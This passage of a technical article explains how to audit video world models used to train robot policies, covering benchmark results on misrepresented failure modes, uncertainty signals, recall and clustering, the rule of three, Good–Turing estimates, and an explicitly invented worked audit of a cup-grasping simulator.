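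On average, the simulators' rates for these two types were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points. When the researchers ran the physics simulator again, its rates differed from those of the first run by 6 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

DW05, the simulator that best tracked success rates, was poor at showing where policies fail. Its correlation with the reference was 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for the stage at which each policy failed. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, respectively. These are averages of correlations over just five policies, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

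Such errors could lead an engineer to fix the wrong thing. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66 per cent of reference attempts and failed at placing in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo's rollouts, those failure rates were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would collect more data on placing blocks, although the policy mostly needs help grasping them.

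WorldFailBench also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven simulators predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 pairs of scenes, 95 per cent of the simulators' predictions understated the change. Training on such videos would do little to teach a policy to handle the two positions differently.

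Generated rollouts can also show failure too often. In a task of putting two tins in a basket, three policies failed to grasp the first tin in 18, 36 and 26 per cent of reference attempts. DreamDojo's rollouts showed this failure 98 to 100 per cent of the time. It was also the most common failure in the reference attempts, but the generated rollouts would hardly ever have shown a policy reaching the rest of the task.

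WorldFailBench includes 400 attempts by a real humanoid robot at sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes. Errors in the rates of the two failure types were smaller for these attempts, between 9 and 24 points. WorldFailBench did not repeat the real attempts to measure how much two sets would differ, so it is unclear how much of the error is due to chance.

All of these comparisons need labelled videos, and an automatic judge can add its own bias towards success when it labels them. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of an automatic judge on 48 real robot attempts, half of them failures. The judge's overall accuracy was 87.5 per cent, but it labelled six of the 24 failures as successes. It made no other mistakes.

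WorldFailBench used a more careful procedure, in which two AI models labelled each video and an expert resolved their disagreements. The models agreed on 90 per cent of the videos, and in a sample of those, 97 per cent of the labels matched human judgement. Two experts then labelled the type and stage of every failure. For a few hundred rollouts, having people label everything is probably simpler.

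### Can a simulator's uncertainty reveal its mistakes?

Real attempts are expensive, so it would help to identify which videos to distrust from the simulator's own calculations. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested three signals that can be computed without real outcomes. Their simulator has 350 million parameters and was trained on 427 hours of simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and Atari games.

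One signal is the round-trip error. The simulator works with compressed versions of images, so a program can turn a predicted version ẑ into an ordinary image, compress it again and measure how much it has changed:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

An image unlike those in the training data tends to change more. The simulator produces each frame by removing noise in steps, and another signal, flow instability, measures how much its estimate of the finished frame still changes in the later steps. The last signal, inter-seed variance, measures how much the simulator's predictions of the next frame differ when it repeats the prediction from the same images and commands with different random noise.

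Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the usual amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 clips that the simulator hadn't trained on, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the generated video.

They also tested whether the signals could detect ignored commands and divergent scenes. They count commands as ignored if replacing them with commands from other clips raises the simulator's error by 10 per cent or less. They count a scene as divergent if the generated video is no closer to the real video than a still image of the last real frame. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

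| Signal | Commands ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

These scores are high, but measuring the amount of motion detects divergent scenes almost as well, possibly because a still image is hard to outperform when little is moving. The scores also seem to compare whole tasks, whereas an engineer needs to know which rollouts of the cup task are wrong. Neither label depends on whether the robot completed the task.

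Swapping the commands is a useful check by itself because it needs only existing recordings. If a simulator produces nearly the same video whatever the commands, it isn't worth auditing further. Passing the test means less, because the videos could differ only in how the arm moves.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add a small network that learns to estimate confidence. For each small part of a generated frame, it gives a probability q that this part is close to the truth. One version trains on the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the part turns out to be close and 0 if it doesn't. If the part is close with probability p, the expected penalty is:

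p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. The network's confidence should then be well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the parts given 80 per cent confidence are right.

The estimates were well calibrated on recordings like those in the training data, but a calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. If 95 per cent of all image parts are accurate, a network that always gives 95 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but locates no errors. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with a fixed definition of "close" and −0.17 for a version that accepts any definition. Both correlations are in the right direction but too weak for deciding whether to keep a particular rollout.

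The examples are more encouraging. In one video, a carrot appears from nowhere in the gripper, and the network marks that area as doubtful. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 attempts on a real robot with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers. In the examples they show, the network marked the distorted areas. But they caution that calibration is guaranteed in theory only for situations like those in the training data, and that the network may fail to track doubtful areas in long videos. If the simulator has trained mostly on successes, the guarantee probably doesn't cover an off-expert action that leads to a slip.

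In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with uncertainty estimates. They studied Dreamer, a simulator that predicts compact states instead of full videos, on four simulated tasks such as walking and hopping. To estimate uncertainty, they trained five networks to predict the next state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

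They then started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar situations. The networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in familiar situations, while the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The simulator had apparently drifted back to states common in its training data, where the networks agree. It also systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions really earned.

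Similarly, when a gripper closes beside a cup, the networks might disagree briefly. The simulator then shows the cup in the gripper, which is common in the training data, and the networks agree for the rest of the rollout. The average uncertainty is low even though the outcome is wrong. Checking the highest uncertainty in each rollout might catch more of these cases, but this needs testing.

Dreamer differs a lot from current video simulators, and the evidence that it drifts towards familiar states is mainly visual. But inter-seed variance has the same weakness in principle. If the simulator shows the cup rising in 19 of 20 samples, the variance is low even if the real cup would not rise.

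Uncertainty signals are therefore reasonable for removing garbled videos and choosing which rollouts to check on the robot, but a simulator can predict the wrong outcome even when its uncertainty is low.

### Counting the failure modes that are missing

A method from research on image generators can compare large sets of real and generated clips without labels for every clip. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar clips lie close together. Precision is the share of generated clips that have a real clip nearby, and recall is the share of real clips that have a generated clip nearby. "Nearby" usually means within the distance between a clip and its closest few neighbours in its own set.

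Recall on the real failures is the more useful measure of failure coverage. If 42 of 60 real failures have a generated failure nearby, recall is 0.70. An engineer should leave successes out of this calculation because they would otherwise dominate the result.

Recall doesn't measure how often each failure appears, though, since one generated slip could lie close to all the real ones. A program can sort the embeddings into clusters and count the real and generated clips in each. A cluster with 12 real clips and no generated ones may be a failure mode missing from the generated batch. Someone still has to watch the clips, because they may be grouped more by the colour of the table than by how the robot failed.

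The most direct check is to label the failure modes in the generated and real rollouts and compare their frequencies, as Yin and colleagues did for several policies in PlayWorld. The engineer then needs to know how significant a missing failure mode is.

If a failure has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

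If a failure doesn't occur in n independent rollouts, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For example, if 300 generated rollouts contain no slips, the simulator probably produces slips less than 1 per cent of the time. If the cup slips in 8 per cent of the real robot's attempts, the generated data clearly underrepresents slips.

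The rule assumes independent rollouts. Suppose an engineer generates ten rollouts from each of 20 starting images, and the image largely determines the outcome. The 200 rollouts are then closer to 20 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1.5 per cent to about 15 per cent. Using many starting images also helps to find local faults in the simulator. *Where World Models Break* (2026) gives an example from a simple navigation task, where the average error in predicted position is 13 pixels from one starting position and 89 from another nearby.

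Rollouts from a deliberate search for failures don't belong in these counts. *Where World Models Break* treats one set of failures found by such a search as examples, not an estimate of how often they occur. Videos that StressDream has steered towards a spill don't belong in the counts either.

The rule of three works for a failure mode that the engineer has thought of. For the others, there is the Good–Turing estimate. Let f₁ be the number of failure modes that occur exactly once in n real rollouts. The probability that the next rollout shows a mode not yet seen is approximately:

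f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one rollout and check whether its failure mode appears in the others. The mode is new only if it occurred once in the full batch, so repeating this check for each of the n rollouts finds a new mode f₁ times.

If 200 real rollouts include three failure modes that occurred once each, about 1.5 per cent of further attempts should fail in some new way. This estimate covers all unseen modes together and doesn't identify them. It also depends on how failures are categorised, because an engineer who splits missed grasps into many narrow types will find more that occurred only once, which raises the estimate.

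The Good–Turing estimate has to be computed from real failures. Suppose a simulator can produce missed grasps and collisions but no slips. In 10,000 generated rollouts, both failure modes occur hundreds of times. No mode occurs exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is zero. That is correct for the simulator, which can't produce any other kind of failure. Generating another 10,000 rollouts would make the engineer more confident in the estimate, but there would still be no slips in the data.

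### Which of these checks have worked on robots?

| Check | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Comparing how often failure modes occur | Real robots, including the humanoid in WorldFailBench |
| Replaying real commands in the simulator | Real robots, in VLAW and WorldOracle |
| Running commands inferred from generated videos | A physics simulator, in RoboWM-Bench |
| Mapping doubtful parts of the image | 50 attempts on a real robot |
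| Hansen and Wang's signals | Simulated tasks only |
| Ensemble disagreement in Dreamer | Simulated tasks only, where it missed growing errors |
| Precision, recall and clusters | Borrowed from statistics and image generation |
| Rule of three and Good–Turing estimate | Borrowed from statistics |

The rule of three is mathematically established, but applying it here requires independent rollouts and consistent labels. A bigger gap is that these tests measure how accurate the simulator is, not how well a policy does after training. *WorldFailBench* leaves open for future work whether checking for realistic failures improves the trained policy.

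### An audit that starts with 200 real rollouts

The following example is invented, including the thresholds. An engineer runs the current policy on the real robot 200 times, moving the cup before each attempt, and keeps the recordings out of the simulator's training data. The policy then makes one attempt in the simulator from each of the 200 starting images, and two people label all the videos.

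Before looking at the results, the engineer decides to accept the batch if it meets these conditions:

- Every failure mode that occurs in at least 2 per cent of real attempts also occurs in the simulator, at a rate that chance could explain.
- When the simulator replays real failures of such a mode, it shows the right failure at least three quarters of the time.
- No more than 10 per cent of the successes in those replays are false.
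- At least three quarters of the generated recoveries work on the real robot.

If the batch fails to meet a condition because of one or two failure modes that the engineer can record, the simulator needs repair. The engineer rejects the simulator if the errors affect most failure modes or if it largely ignores the commands.

| Outcome | Real attempts | Simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 140 | 160 |
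| Missed grasp | 28 | 24 |
| Slip | 16 | 0 |
| Collision | 10 | 9 |
| Premature release | 4 | 3 |
| Cable catches on the shelf | 1 | 0 |
| Finger sticks in the cup's handle | 1 | 0 |
| Video too garbled to label | 0 | 4 |

The simulator's rollouts contain no slips, even though its overall figures are close to the real ones. The success rates, 70 and 80 per cent, are fairly close, and the rates of the six failure modes differ by only 2 percentage points on average, much less than the errors in WorldFailBench. By the rule of three, the simulator's slip rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. The real rate is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 13, so chance can't reasonably explain the difference.

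The engineer can't, however, conclude anything from the missing cable and handle failures. If each has a real rate of 0.5 per cent, each has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 simulated attempts. Two failure modes occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that about 1 per cent (2/200) of further attempts will fail in a way that hasn't come up yet. This figure is very rough because it is based on only two modes.

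Next, the engineer replays the commands from all 200 real attempts in the simulator, to check whether failures follow the actions that cause them.

| Real outcome | Attempts | Same outcome shown | Success shown instead | Other failure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 140 | 129 | – | 11 |
| Missed grasp | 28 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| Slip | 16 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Collision | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Premature release | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
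| Cable or handle | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The simulator shows 152 successes, of which 23 are false. If the engineer kept all 152 rollouts for imitation, about 15 per cent would be wrong, which is over the limit. Slips cause 14 of the 23 false successes. Without those 14, the share would be 6.5 per cent.

The top row gives the false alarms, which Xu and colleagues measure alongside optimism. The simulator wrongly shows 11 of the 140 real successes (8 per cent) as failures.

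To check recoveries, the engineer finds nine simulated attempts in which the gripper misses the cup, backs off and grasps it on the second try. The engineer recreates each situation on the real robot and runs the generated commands from there. Seven of the nine succeed, just enough to pass. None of the nine shows the robot saving a slipping cup, so the batch can't teach the policy that recovery.

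Training on the batch as it is would be risky, especially with reinforcement learning, because the simulator rewards the weak grips that drop real cups. But the other common failure modes pass the check and slips are easy to record, so the engineer chooses a repair. This means repeating successful demonstrations on the real robot with grips of different strengths until 45 have dropped the cup and 45 have held it.

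The engineer trains the simulator on 30 attempts that dropped the cup and 30 that held it, and keeps 15 of each for testing. After training, the simulator shows a slip in 12 of the 15 test attempts that dropped the cup and in 2 of the 15 that held it. Because the old batch still contains the false successes, the engineer then generates a new one and repeats the comparison with the original 200 attempts.

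This time, 13 of the 200 simulated attempts show a slip, compared with 16 in reality. In the replays, the simulator reproduces 12 of the 16 real slips and turns three into successes. It now shows 139 successes, of which 12 (9 per cent) are false. The other conditions still hold, so the engineer accepts the new batch for training. The batch still has no cable or handle failures and no examples of the robot saving a slipping cup, so the engineer would have to record those separately.

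If the simulator needs several more repairs, the engineer should collect new real attempts for the comparison. Otherwise, the repairs may gradually fit the simulator to these 200 attempts.

The decision also applies only to the current policy, so the engineer needs new real attempts once training has changed the policy. In 50 attempts, a new failure mode that affects 6 per cent of attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of occurring at least once, but one that affects 1 per cent has only a 39 per cent chance.
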